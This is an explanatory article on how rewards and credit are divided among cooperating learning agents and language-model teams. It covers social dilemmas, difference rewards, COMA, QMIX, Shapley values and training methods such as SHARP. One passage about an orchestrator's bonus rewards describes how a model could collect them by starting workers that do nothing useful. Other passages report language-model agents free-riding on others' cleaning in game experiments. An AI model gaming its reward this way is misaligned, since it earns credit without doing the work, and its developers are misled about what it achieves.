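# Reward Sharing and Credit Assignment Among Cooperating AI Agents and Humans

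## What is being divided, and why is dividing it hard?

When several agents produce a result together, someone has to decide how much each of them gets, and often also work out how much each contributed. The second task is called credit assignment. Reward sharing is any arrangement that gives part of one agent's reward to another. Partners can share rewards without assigning credit, for example by splitting their earnings equally. Even if they know exactly who did what, they still have to decide whether the largest contributor should keep the most.

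Much of the technical work on both problems comes from multi-agent reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which several programs learn by trial and error in the same environment. An agent is anything that observes its surroundings and chooses actions, such as a game-playing network, a language model with access to tools, or a person. It chooses actions using its policy, a function that takes what the agent has observed and returns a probability for each available action, and it learns by changing that policy.

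### Three meanings of "reward"

In reinforcement learning, reward is a number that the training algorithm uses to adjust the agent's policy, making actions that preceded high rewards more likely. The agent need not represent this number, and the number has no further effect once training stops.

A payoff stated in a prompt, by contrast, is text. A researcher tells a language model that a certain choice earns 3 points, and the model makes a choice. The resulting score doesn't change the model's weights (the numerical parameters set by training). If the stated payoff affects the choice, that is because earlier training disposed the model to respond to such sentences.

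Reward can also have its everyday meaning of money or credit that goes to a person or an owner. If a shopping agent negotiates a discount, for example, the discount belongs to its user. People have uses for money, and if they dislike their share, they can work less, quit, or stop using the agent.

Evidence about one of these need not hold for another, as experiments show. In *Artificial Effort*, Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026) gave 23 language models eight tasks that economists use to measure human effort, such as adding numbers and counting zeros in a grid. One version of the prompt ruled out any bonus and another promised $0.50 for each correct answer. Average accuracy was 68.1% without the promise and 68.6% with it, a difference well within chance. Nobody paid the bonus, and any payment would have gone to whoever was running the model. Belotti and colleagues argue that a model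 has no effort to hold back, since each query triggers a fixed computation. That seems too hasty for models that can vary how long they reason before answering, but the result does not depend on the explanation. Stated payoffs may still affect how a model chooses between options, which is different from how hard it tries.

The wording around the payoffs can affect a model's choices as much as the payoffs themselves. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) compares how OpenAI's GPT-4o plays six two-player games under two sets of instructions, with the payoffs unchanged. One of the three choice rates that the paper tracks was between 0.86 and 1.00 in every game with the original instructions, but 0.08 or lower with a machine-optimised rewording.

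How a model handles money on a person's behalf is also weak evidence about that person. *Cash or Comfort?* (2025) tested what compensation, from €0.10 to €1,000, language models would accept for an inconvenience to their user. Translating the prompt from English into another language raised the sum they accepted in nearly every case, sometimes by as much as a hundredfold. The value of the user's time is very unlikely to change that much with the language of the prompt.

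### Individual reward and team reward

The standard model of agents acting together over time is the Markov game. At each step the game is in some state, and every agent picks an action on the basis of what it can observe, which is usually only part of that state. The joint actions, together with chance, determine the next state and each agent's reward. Agent i tries to maximise its expected return

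R_i = r_i(0) + γ r_i(1) + γ² r_i(2) + …

where r_i(t) is its reward at step t and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

The reward r_i can be individual or shared by the team. An individual reward records what happened to agent i, such as eating an apple. With a team reward, every member receives the same number, usually the sum or average of what all of them earned. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2025) places the team reward at one end of a scale of sharing, where each of n agents keeps 1/n of its own reward and divides the rest equally among the others. At the other end, each agent keeps its entire reward.

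Both ends cause trouble, for opposite reasons, and a game with two players and one move is enough to see why.

### A Prisoner's Dilemma

Suppose two players simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect. A player who defects earns 1, while one who cooperates earns nothing but gives the other player 3. The table lists the row player's payoff first.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
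| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Defect** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting yields 4 instead of 3 if the other player cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other player defects. Because defecting is better in both cases, game theorists call it the dominant choice. But each switch from cooperation to defection gains the defector only 1 and lowers the other player's payoff by 3, so the pair's total falls from 6 to 4 when one defects and to 2 when both do. Two players who each make the dominant choice therefore get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

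This is a social dilemma, a situation in which each agent can gain by defecting but all do better if all cooperate. *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes two motives for defecting. Greed is the prospect of exploiting a cooperator (getting 4 instead of 3), and fear is the prospect of being exploited (defecting gets 1 instead of 0). The Prisoner's Dilemma has both. The player who collects 4 is also free-riding, which means taking a share of a joint benefit without helping to produce it.

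The game also shows that training models on a payoff can lead to very different behaviour from describing the payoff in a prompt. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) had several open-source language models play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, with the moves relabelled A and B so that the models could not simply recognise the game. Before training, every model earned more than it would have from constant mutual defection. The researchers then trained each player on its own payoffs, and all the models drifted toward defection, even though the rules had not changed. Prompting alone would therefore have suggested that the models were fairly cooperative, which was no longer true after training.

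### Cleanup and Harvest

Real cooperation is rarely a single choice between two options, so researchers use small grid-based video games in which agents have to learn how to cooperate as well as whether to. Two of these games, Cleanup and Harvest, recur throughout the field. In the versions used by Hughes and colleagues, five players move around a map, each seeing only part of it, and a player gets a reward of 1 for each apple it eats.

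In Cleanup, apples grow in a field, but their growth depends on a river some distance away. Waste builds up in the river and slows apple growth, and once it covers 40% of the river, no apples grow at all. The game starts just past that point, so somebody must clean before anyone can eat. Cleaning earns no reward, and it keeps the agent away from the field, where others eat the apples its work made possible.

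In Harvest, an apple's chance of growing back depends on how many other apples remain within two squares. At each step the chance is 5% with three or more neighbours, 2% with two, 0.5% with one, and zero with none. If the players strip a patch bare, it stays bare for the rest of the 1,000-step game. The group does best if players leave some apples uneaten, but each player does best in the short run by eating whatever is in reach. In both games a player can also fine another, which lowers its own reward by 1 and the target's by 50.

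Cleanup is a public-goods problem, in which an individual must give something up to provide what everyone shares. Harvest is a commons problem, in which an individual can benefit by depleting what everyone shares. This difference affects how to divide the proceeds. *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (2026) contrasts Cleanup with dilemmas of symmetric restraint, in which every agent faces the same temptation. Harvest fits that description, whereas Cleanup rewards a division of labour. Willis and colleagues recorded one run of Cleanup in which seven agents shared part of their rewards, and one of them became a full-time cleaner and harvested no apples. Judged by its individual reward, that agent contributed nothing, although the others could hardly have eaten without it.

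*Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (2025) reports that Cleanup is a social dilemma for human groups too. When enough others are contributing, a player does better to stop contributing, which matches what Hughes and colleagues had found for learning agents.

### Individual rewards invite defection

Agents rewarded only for their own apples do badly in both games. Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained the same algorithm under different reward schemes in *SocialJax*, a suite of fast versions of such games. In Cleanup, agents with individual rewards ended with an average return of 0, because nobody cleaned enough for apples to grow, while agents with a team reward averaged 970. In the open-field version of Harvest, the averages were 67 with individual rewards and 420 with a team reward.

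Sustaining a shared resource gets harder as the group grows. An agent that picks an apple from a shared orchard keeps the whole apple but bears only a fraction of the loss in future growth, and that fraction shrinks with every additional agent. In the Harvest experiments of Willis and colleagues, groups of two to four agents kept their orchard going in all five training runs. With five to seven agents, performance collapsed because the agents quickly ate all the apples and none grew back.

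Those agents learned from a training signal. *OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) instead tested eight language models, among them Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, whose weights never changed and whose only reward was a score in the prompt. The models played extended versions of the two games in which they also had to discover hidden rules, such as which tools remove which waste. Five copies of one model played five rounds on the same map and carried notes from each round to the next. For nearly every model, fewer agents did most of the cleaning as the rounds went on. This can be sensible specialisation, and may have been for Claude Opus 5.5, whose total cleaning and returns stayed high. GPT-6 Sol and three other models cleaned less in later rounds and earned less. In the Harvest version, every team exhausted the orchard before the round ended.

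When five different models played together, Claude Opus 5.5 kept cleaning and earned far less than it had among copies of itself, while the models that cleaned least gained most. In the orchard, it stopped holding back from picking apples, and it wrote in its notes that apples left to regrow mostly went to others. The study covers only three sampled maps per game, so small differences between models mean little, but the direction of the results is consistent with the incentives.

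According to the notes, the failure may also be partly a credit assignment problem. An agent that sees only its own apples may attribute a good round to its own harvesting and overlook the cleaning that made the apples grow. It then free-rides partly because it has misjudged what produced its reward.

### A team reward hides who did what

The obvious remedy is to reward everyone for the total, which removes the conflict of interest. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, cooperating adds 3 to the sum of both payoffs and defecting adds only 1, so a player who receives the sum always does better by cooperating. But suppose a player has to learn this by trial and error and sees only the total. If one player cooperates and the other defects, both receive 4, regardless of which one cooperated.

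With more agents the problem grows. Yang and Liu (2026), in *Descent-Guided Policy Gradient for Scalable Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, write the variance of the learning signal that each of N agents receives from a team reward as approximately

σ²(self) + (N − 1) × σ²(others)

where the first term comes from the agent's own experimentation and the second from that of its teammates. If the two variances are equal, an agent in a team of ten gets nine-tenths of its noise from the other nine. Keeping the error constant then takes more data in proportion to the size of the team. Variance is not the whole story, though. *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments* (2017) contains a toy example in which the variance falls as the team grows, and yet the chance that a learning step goes in the right direction shrinks exponentially. The useful part of the signal can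 evidently fade faster than the noise does.

More observation would help, but agents usually see little of one another. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning* (2023) explains that agents have difficulty telling a teammate's exploration from chance, and that seeing only part of the game makes this harder.

One consequence is the lazy agent, which learns to do little because its teammates' work already earns the team reward. *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (Sunehag, Lever and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with a two-player football team rewarded for the number of goals it scores. One player becomes the better scorer. When the weaker player shoots, the result is worse on average, so it learns not to shoot and never gets the practice it needs to improve. In the paper's experiments, a single learner controlling two agents ended up with one agent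 active and the other idle.

Laziness of this kind differs from free-riding, though the two are easily confused. The SocialJax paper (Guo and colleagues) describes free-riding as agents benefiting from others' efforts without contributing. A free-rider does well as measured by its own reward, whereas the idle footballer is failing at its own objective, since both it and its teammate would score higher if it learned to play. The lazy agent therefore needs better information about what its actions achieve, rather than the different incentive a free-rider needs. *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (2025) calls lazy agents a persistent challenge in teams of language models as well.

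In the Harvest runs of Willis and colleagues, seven agents trained on what was in effect a team reward collected less in total than one agent had collected alone. In the SocialJax experiments on Cleanup, a compromise between team and individual rewards did better than either. When an apple eaten by a teammate counted half as much to an agent as an apple of its own, the average return was 1,780, compared with 970 for the team reward and 0 for individual rewards, though returns varied a good deal between runs. Guo and colleagues hypothesize that the remaining self-interest makes it easier for agents to tell which of their actions led to reward. In open-field Harvest, the same compromise reached only 283, compared with 420 for the full team reward, so no single ratio suits every game.

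Agents trained on a team reward are also vulnerable to selfish outsiders. Piche and colleagues trained language models on the sum of both players' payoffs in a bargaining game over coins. Paired with each other, these models earned 49.9 per round, close to the maximum. Paired with models trained only on their own payoffs, they earned 17.5 while their partners earned 50.6. Two selfish models playing each other earned 27.5 each, so the cooperative models would have earned more against selfish partners by playing selfishly too.

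Some researchers address these problems by changing agents' preferences, for instance by adding inequity aversion, a dislike of unequal rewards. Others keep the common goal and try to estimate how much each member contributed to it. The best-known measure is the Shapley value, an agent's marginal contribution averaged over every order in which the team could be assembled.

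## How can a team's reward be traced to each member's contribution?

Suppose a software team has a coder A, a tester B and a third member C. A earns 4 alone and 10 with B. B and C earn nothing without A, and C adds nothing to any group.

| Who works | Team earns |
|---|---|
| Nobody, B, C, or B and C | 0 |
| A, or A and C | 4 |
| A and B, or all three | 10 |

All three turn up and the team earns 10. An equal split would give each member 3.33, rewarding C for what amounts to idling. A better split requires working out what the team would have earned in other circumstances, and the methods differ mainly in which circumstances they compare.

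### Difference rewards

The most direct comparison is with the same team minus one member. The difference reward of agent i is

D_i = G(z) − G(z with i's action replaced by a default)

where z stands for everyone's actions, G is the team reward, and the default is usually to do nothing. Without A the team would have earned 0, so A's difference reward is 10 − 0 = 10. B's is 10 − 4 = 6, and C's is 10 − 10 = 0.

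Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer (1999), in *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems*, called this the "wonderful life utility", after the Frank Capra film, and gave two reasons for training agents on it. First, the subtracted term does not depend on what agent i does, so any change in i's action that raises D_i raises the team reward G by the same amount. *Improving Search Algorithms by Using Intelligent Coordinates* notes that this holds for any subtracted quantity that the agent cannot affect. Second, teammates' behaviour affects both terms, so the subtraction removes much of the noise that makes a plain team reward hard to learn from.

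One test of difference rewards used a version of the El Farol bar problem, in which 168 agents each choose one of seven nights to visit a bar. A night with x visitors is worth x·e^(−x/6) to the group. This value peaks at six visitors, so the best outcome is six people on each of six nights and everyone else on the seventh. Agents trained on the team reward eventually found this optimum, but they took about 6,500 weeks, more than 30 times as long as agents trained on difference rewards. When only one night of the week counted, they took five times as long as the agents trained on difference rewards.

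Wolpert and his co-authors also tried dividing each night's value equally among that night's visitors. These payments add up exactly to what the group produces, but they gave the worst results of the three methods, and the results deteriorated over time. In a typical run, the week's total at week 2,000 was 13.05 with difference rewards, 6.01 with the team reward and 3.25 with the equal division. Under the equal division, the agents had spread out evenly, about 24 to a night. Each visitor then collects about 0.018 but lowers the night's value by about 0.058, because most of the loss from crowding falls on the other visitors.

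Difference rewards account for a change by only one agent at a time. Suppose C were a second tester, just as good as B, and one tester were enough for the team to reach 10. Removing either tester would leave the team's reward at 10, so each would have a difference reward of 0. That value is correct for each tester separately, but if both stopped testing, the team's reward would fall back to 4.

Difference rewards are also difficult to use in practice. As Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017) point out in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, each agent's reward requires a separate simulation of what would have happened if that agent had taken a default action. Someone also has to choose the default action, and the right choice is often unclear.

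### COMA's counterfactual baseline

Foerster and colleagues' method, COMA (counterfactual multi-agent), replaces the extra simulations with a learned estimate. During training, a neural network called the critic receives the full state s and everyone's actions u, and learns to predict the team's return, Q(s, u). Each agent's policy uses only what that agent can observe, so the agents don't need the critic after training. Researchers call this arrangement centralised training with decentralised execution, and most methods in this area use it.

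COMA then compares what agent a did with the average of what it might have done, keeping everyone else's actions fixed:

A_a(s, u) = Q(s, u) − Σ π_a(u′) · Q(s, u with a's action replaced by u′)

The sum runs over all the agent's possible actions u′, and π_a(u′) is the probability its current policy gives to each. This second term is the counterfactual baseline, and it removes the need for a default action. The baseline does not depend on the action the agent took, so subtracting it makes the learning signal less noisy without changing its expected direction.

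Suppose the coder is working and B tests half the time. B's baseline is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 7, so testing gets an advantage of +3 and idling gets −3. Once B has learned to test 90% of the time, the baseline is 9.4 and testing gets only +0.6. If B always tests, the advantage is 0. Testing still contributes as much to the team as before, but B has nothing left to learn, and Foerster and colleagues count the shrinking signal as a source of stability. The advantage would make no sense as a wage, because the most reliable tester would earn the least.

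"Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients" tested COMA on small battles in the strategy game StarCraft, with a separate agent controlling each unit. The most informative comparison is with a version that kept the central critic but used an ordinary baseline, the estimated value of the state. COMA won more battles than this version in all four scenarios: 87% versus 83%, 81% versus 71%, 82% versus 76%, and 47% versus 39%. The gains are moderate, and the confidence intervals overlap in three of the four scenarios.

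### Value decomposition: VDN and QMIX

COMA estimates the value of a joint action and then works out each agent's part in it. Value decomposition builds the parts into the estimate from the start. In the value-decomposition network (VDN) of Sunehag and colleagues, each agent has a network that gives a number Q_i for every action open to that agent, and the team's estimated value is the sum:

Q_tot = Q_1 + Q_2 + … + Q_n

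Training adjusts all the networks so that the sum predicts the team's return, without anyone having to supply individual rewards. Because a sum is highest when each of its terms is highest, each agent can pick the action with its own highest Q_i, and together these choices form the joint action with the highest Q_tot.

The table uses the coder and tester to show what this leaves out. It omits C because C affects nothing. It gives the true payoffs first, then the best-fitting sum in brackets, assuming that the agents try all four combinations equally often.

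| | B idles | B tests |
|---|---|---|
| **A idles** | 0 (−1.5) | 0 (1.5) |
| **A codes** | 4 (5.5) | 10 (8.5) |

No sum can match these payoffs exactly, because testing is worth 6 if A codes and nothing if A doesn't. The best fit is off by 1.5 for every pair of actions, although both agents still choose correctly. In that fit, coding adds 7 and testing adds 3, which is what each is worth averaged over the other agent's two choices. The Q_i shouldn't be read as contributions, because adding 5 to all of A's numbers and subtracting 5 from all of B's would leave every prediction unchanged, so training can't determine which version is right.

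Errors of this kind can lead to bad decisions. *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues, 2020) describes a two-step task in which one agent first chooses which of two games both agents will play. The first game always gives a reward of 7. The second gives 8 if both agents choose the right action, 1 if only one does, and 0 if neither does. VDN estimated the reward of 8 at about 6.5, so its agents chose the first game and received 7.

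QMIX, the method that Rashid and colleagues developed, replaces the sum with another neural network, which can combine the individual values in nonlinear ways and adapt the combination to the state. The one restriction is monotonicity:

∂Q_tot / ∂Q_i ≥ 0 for every agent i

QMIX keeps the weights of its mixing network non-negative, so raising one agent's value never lowers the team's. This ensures that each agent's own best choice is part of the team's best choice. QMIX learned the two-step game correctly and received a reward of 8. It can also represent the coder-tester payoffs exactly, because neither coding nor testing ever makes the team worse off.

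Monotonicity fails when an agent's best action depends on what a teammate is doing at the same moment. Suppose that the coder and tester each have to pick a software framework. The payoffs are those of a table that Rashid and colleagues use to show the limits of QMIX:

| | B picks old | B picks new |
|---|---|---|
| **A picks old** | 2 | 1 |
| **A picks new** | 1 | 8 |

QMIX gives A one value for "old" and one for "new", regardless of B's choice. If "new" has the higher value, switching from old to new can never lower the team's value, yet in the left-hand column the payoff drops from 2 to 1. If "old" has the higher value, switching from new to old can never lower the team's value, yet the payoff drops in the right-hand column. Equal values would make the two rows identical. So QMIX must get some of the table wrong, although in this case it still finds the pair of choices with a payoff of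 8.

QMIX does not always find the best option. *Beyond Monotonicity* (Hu, Cui and colleagues, 2025) tested it on a game in which two agents have three actions each. The agents earn 12 if both choose the first action, lose 12 if only one does, and get 0 otherwise. QMIX learned that the first action was bad, and its agents settled for 0. Without the monotonicity constraint, the same kind of network learned the whole payoff table, and its agents earned 12.

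This is surprising because the constraint was meant to guarantee that individual and joint choices agree. Hu and colleagues prove, for one-shot games and under some technical assumptions, that learning is unstable wherever the network predicts the payoffs perfectly but the agents' own values lead them to the wrong joint action. The proof requires agents that mostly choose what currently looks best to them, and the result fails if they explore purely at random. The unconstrained version also beat QMIX and two more flexible successors, QTRAN and QPLEX, on hard StarCraft and football tasks. But in those tests the researchers also gave it a bonus for exploring unfamiliar states and a different training target, so removing the constraint may account for only part of the difference.

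### The Shapley value and its axioms

A difference reward measures what an agent adds to a team of all the other members. The Shapley value is the average of what the agent adds when it joins, taken over every order in which the members could join. A team of three has six such orders.

| Order of arrival | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| A, C, B | 4 | 6 | 0 |
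| C, A, B | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| B, A, C | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| B, C, A | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| **Average** | **7** | **3** | **0** |

In general, if v(S) is what a coalition S (any subset of the n agents) can earn, the Shapley value of agent i is

φ_i = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over all coalitions S that do not include i. The first bracket is the share of arrival orders in which exactly the members of S come before i.

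The main argument for this particular average is that it is the only rule that satisfies four conditions, which Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) set out in *An Axiomatic Framework for Reinforcement Learning in Open Multi-Agent Systems*:

- Efficiency: the shares add up to what the whole team earns.
- Symmetry: two agents that add the same amount to every coalition get the same share.
- Dummy player: an agent that adds nothing to any coalition gets nothing.
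- Additivity: an agent's share of two games combined is the sum of its shares in each.

The example shows why these allow only one division. Its payoffs are the sum of those from two separate projects, one worth 4 that needs only A and one worth 6 that needs both A and B. B and C are dummies in the first project, so A gets all 4. In the second, A and B are interchangeable and C is a dummy, so A and B get 3 each. In total, A gets 7, B gets 3 and C gets 0. Every game breaks down into projects of this kind in exactly one way (some may have negative values), so the same reasoning fixes the division for any game.

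Without the efficiency condition, Wang and colleagues arrive at the Banzhaf index instead of the Shapley value. The Banzhaf index gives equal weight to every coalition an agent could join, rather than to every order in which the agents could arrive. In the coder and tester example, it also gives 7, 3 and 0. But if a job worth 10 required all three members, the Shapley value would give each of them 3.33, while the Banzhaf index would give each 2.5 and leave 2.5 unassigned.

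These definitions concern a single payoff, while reinforcement learning deals with long sequences of actions. *Shapley Value Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines a Shapley value for every state of a Markov game and proves that efficiency, symmetry and the dummy-player property still hold.

Wang and colleagues take a different route: they build the conditions into training and never average over coalitions at all. To enforce efficiency, for example, they give agent i at each step the reward

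R_t − Σ [ V_j(s_t) − γ V_j(s_t+1) ]

with the sum running over the other agents j. Here R_t is the team reward and V_j is agent j's estimated share of the team's future return, so agent i receives what the others' estimates do not already account for. The researchers tested this on teams where the designer controls only some of the members, and it improved two existing algorithms. In some settings, agents did better still with the Banzhaf version, whose credits need not add up.

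Another way to judge a division is to check whether any group could earn more by leaving. A division is in the core if every coalition receives at least what it could earn by itself. The shares 7, 3 and 0 are in the core. The equal split is not, since A could earn 4 alone and A and B could earn 10 without C. Shapley values are not always in the core. If C is a second tester as good as B, the values become 8, 1 and 1, so A and B get 9 together but could earn 10 without C. The only division in the core then gives the coder everything, which few people would call fair to the testers.

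The Shapley value is guaranteed to lie in the core only if the game is convex, meaning that an agent adds at least as much to a larger coalition as to a smaller one within it. Ji, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Cooperative Game-Theoretic Credit Assignment for Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via the Core* that learning problems often lack this property and that the core may even be empty, so they look for the division that comes closest to satisfying every coalition.

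### The cost of exact values, and sampling

An exact calculation requires the value of all 2ⁿ coalitions of n agents. Three agents have 8 coalitions, ten have 1,024, and twenty have more than a million. Difference rewards require only one counterfactual per agent. In reinforcement learning, each coalition's value is also an estimate, and it changes as the agents learn.

The usual remedy is to draw some arrival orders at random, record what each agent adds in each order, and take the average. The coder adds 4 in half of the orders and 10 in the other half, which gives a standard deviation of 3. An average over 100 random orders will therefore typically be off by about 0.3, and an average over 10,000 by about 0.03. The error depends on the number of samples and how much an agent's contribution varies, and it does not automatically grow with the number of coalitions. This makes large teams manageable,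 provided that the estimates of coalition values are reasonably accurate.

In *A Historical Interaction-Enhanced Shapley Policy Gradient Algorithm for Multi-Agent Credit Assignment*, Ding, Sun and colleagues (2025) train a network to estimate what an agent adds to a coalition, then average the estimates over sampled coalitions. They worry that a wrong estimate could leave an agent with too little reward to learn from for a long time. So they split half of the team's value equally and divide the other half by Shapley value, which they compare to a base salary with a bonus. In the example, A gets 5.17, B gets 3.17 and C gets 1.67.

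Ding and colleagues state a theorem that this hybrid lies in the core of every convex game, meaning that no group of members could earn more by leaving. That cannot be right as stated, because the coder-tester game is convex, and in it A and B together receive 8.33 but could earn 10 on their own. The hybrid may still be good for training, but the case for it has to rest on the experiments rather than the theorem. In those experiments it outperformed other methods, particularly on robot tasks that require close coordination.

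### Learning signals and payments

So far, testing has taken B no effort. Now suppose it takes effort worth 4, which B alone bears. Testing raises the team's earnings by 6, so it is still worth doing. The table shows what each rule assigns when everyone works, and how much B gains from testing after subtracting the value of the effort.

| Rule | A | B | C | Total | B's net gain from testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
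| Team reward to everyone | 10 | 10 | 10 | 30 | +2 |
| Difference rewards | 10 | 6 | 0 | 16 | +2 |
| Shapley value | 7 | 3 | 0 | 10 | −1 |
| Equal split | 3.33 | 3.33 | 3.33 | 10 | −2 |

Testing is worthwhile for B only under the team reward and the difference rewards, and both add up to more than the 10 that the team produced. This doesn't matter for a training algorithm, because its rewards aren't money, but a firm that paid its staff this way would need another 6.

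Scaling the difference rewards down to add up to 10 would give A 6.25 and B 3.75, and B would again be slightly better off idling. The Shapley value adds up to 10 and gives C nothing, which seems fair, but B receives only half of what testing adds and bears its whole cost. Rewards that work well as a learning signal may therefore not add up to the team's reward, and a division that does add up can still give some agents the wrong incentive. Economists have proved a general version of this conflict for teams whose members' effort nobody can observe.

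How well a credit assignment method works in training is therefore poor evidence of how well it would work as a pay scheme, and vice versa. The axioms behind the Shapley value describe a reasonable way to divide a result once it exists, but they don't cover effort or learning.

### Which methods researchers still use

Few researchers would now choose COMA, an early method, to train a team. Rashid and colleagues found that VDN, QMIX and even agents that learned independently from the team reward all clearly outperformed it across 14 StarCraft scenarios. *An Extended Benchmarking of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Papadopoulos, Kontogiannis and colleagues, 2025) compared 11 algorithms on fully cooperative tasks, and COMA was again among the weakest. Its counterfactual baseline has remained useful for longer than the full algorithm. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent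 Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026) includes COMA in the conceptual toolkit for training teams of language models.

VDN and QMIX are still standard baselines, for example in *Coordination Matters* (2026), though QPLEX generally did better than QMIX in tests by Papadopoulos and colleagues. Shapley values remain an active research topic, with recent papers by Ding, Wang and their colleagues.

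MAPPO, a widely used algorithm, gives every agent the same team-level signal without separating their contributions, yet it was among the most consistent performers in the 2025 comparison. Its success challenges the case for tracing individual contributions, since it suggests that on many benchmark tasks a stable learning algorithm matters more than precise credit.

Ji and colleagues reply with cases in which a shared signal is misleading. In one, two agents try new actions together and the result is 5 worse than usual. The first agent's new action would have improved the result by 5 if its teammate had behaved as usual, yet a shared signal discourages both actions equally. Their method assigns +2.5 to the first agent and −7.5 to the second, which add up to the same −5. They report that it outperforms existing methods on games, football and simulated robots.

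Most of these methods were designed for agents that choose from a fixed set of moves. A language model produces text of any length, and *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) warns that adapting QMIX or COMA to such actions is not straightforward. Counterfactuals also take a lot of computation when each one requires running a whole team of models again. For this reason, *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Jiang, Zhu and Zhu, 2026) tries to estimate contributions from a single run.

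## Does individual credit improve teams of language models?

Individual credit improved teams of language models in the few published training experiments, but the gains were smaller than the headline figures suggest. A team trained with one method, SHARP, scored 1.75 points out of 100 higher than a comparable team trained with a shared reward. A study of lazy agents found a larger gain, but the study changed several things at once. Other studies estimate which agents contributed to a finished run but don't use the estimates for training.

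### Where credit can go

Language models in a team exchange written messages, and often one model starts the others. In a common arrangement, an orchestrator (or planner) splits a question into parts, starts a worker for each part, reads the workers' reports and writes the answer.

Zhang calls the record of such a run an orchestration trace. It is a graph of events, such as starting a worker or calling a tool, with links showing which events depended on which. A training signal can attach to the trace at eight levels.

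| Level | Example from a team researching a question |
|---|---|
| Team | The final answer was correct |
| Orchestrator | The decision to start a third worker |
| Role | Everything that agents did as searchers |
| Agent | One worker's whole contribution |
| Turn | One round of that worker's activity |
| Message | The report it sent back |
| Tool call | A single web search |
| Token | One word, or part of a word, in the report |

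Most research falls near the middle of this list. Of the 84 works that Zhang catalogued, 23 assign credit to individual agents, but only two assign it to individual messages. One of the two, C3, estimates a message's contribution by replacing it with alternatives. Crediting individual messages matters because their value varies so much. A warning that a plan won't work can rescue a long run, while most of what the same agent writes may be routine.

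It is even harder to assign credit for the orchestrator's decisions. If the orchestrator starts a worker and the team succeeds, nobody knows whether the team would have succeeded without that worker. Zhang argues that records of ordinary runs can't settle this, because they don't show what would have happened otherwise. Someone has to try both options from the same point or make strong assumptions about the untried one. The Shapley value doesn't solve the problem either, because it assumes a fixed set of members.

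The Chinese company Moonshot AI has published a partial workaround for Kimi K2.5, a system whose orchestrator can direct up to 100 workers. The orchestrator's reward is

r = r_perf + λ₁ r_parallel + λ₂ r_finish

where r_perf is the result of the task, r_parallel rewards finishing faster than a single agent would, and r_finish rewards getting every worker to complete its job. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ shrink to zero during training. Without the bonuses, the orchestrator might never learn to delegate, but if they stayed in place it could collect them by starting workers that do nothing useful. The bonuses encourage delegation in general and do not measure what any particular worker added. Zhang found no method that credits an orchestrator for deciding not to start a worker, and none that trains it to decide when to stop.

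### The shared-reward baseline

MAGRPO, a 2025 method for training language models to collaborate, shows what a team reward looks like in this setting. It extends GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a standard algorithm for training single models. The team attempts the same task several times, and each attempt k gets the advantage

A_k = (R_k − average reward) / standard deviation

In MAGRPO, if success earns a reward of 1 and failure earns 0, and two of four attempts succeed, the successful attempts get an advantage of +1 and the failed ones get −1. Every agent in an attempt gets the same advantage, so MAGRPO has the usual weakness of a team reward, which is that agents get the same credit whether or not they contributed to the result.

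The evidence for individual credit comes from comparisons with MATPO and ReMA, two systems that, like MAGRPO, give the team's result to every agent. Neither SHARP nor the lazy-agent method was tested against MAGRPO itself.

Teams can also learn better from a shared reward without any estimate of each agent's contribution. A method called Dr. MAS compares each agent's rewards with that agent's own average instead of the whole team's. *From Reasoning to Agentic* reports that this raised scores on maths tasks by 5.6% and kept training stable where the ordinary multi-agent version of GRPO broke down. Tests of individual credit have to separate its effect from gains of this kind.

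### SHARP uses difference rewards

*Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) introduces SHARP, short for Shapley-based Hierarchical Attribution for Reinforcement Policy. The main version uses one model, Qwen3-8B, which plays both the planner and the workers under different prompts. Each agent's reward is

0.9 × team result + 0.9 × marginal credit + 0.1 × tool score

The team result is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise, and the tool score measures whether the agent's tool calls were valid. A worker's marginal credit is

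credit_m = R(run) − R(run with worker m masked)

SHARP's marginal credit is a difference reward, not a Shapley value as the method's name suggests. Both Zhang and *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey by the same author, describe SHARP as sampling, but its formula and pseudocode don't sample any coalitions. Two workers who find the same decisive fact therefore each get zero marginal credit, like the interchangeable testers in the earlier example.

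The table shows what a worker receives in each case, assuming a tool score of 1.

| Team's answer | Answer without this worker | Marginal credit | Worker's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | +1 | 1.9 |
| Right | Right | 0 | 1.0 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 | 0.1 |
| Wrong | Right | −1 | −0.8 |

SHARP weakens the incentive to free-ride but doesn't remove it, because a worker that made no difference still receives a much higher reward when the team succeeds. The planner's marginal credit is the average of its workers' positive credits, multiplied by a constant. Starting extra workers that don't help lowers this average. The algorithm makes eight attempts at each question and then, as in Dr. MAS, compares each agent's rewards across these attempts with that agent's own average.

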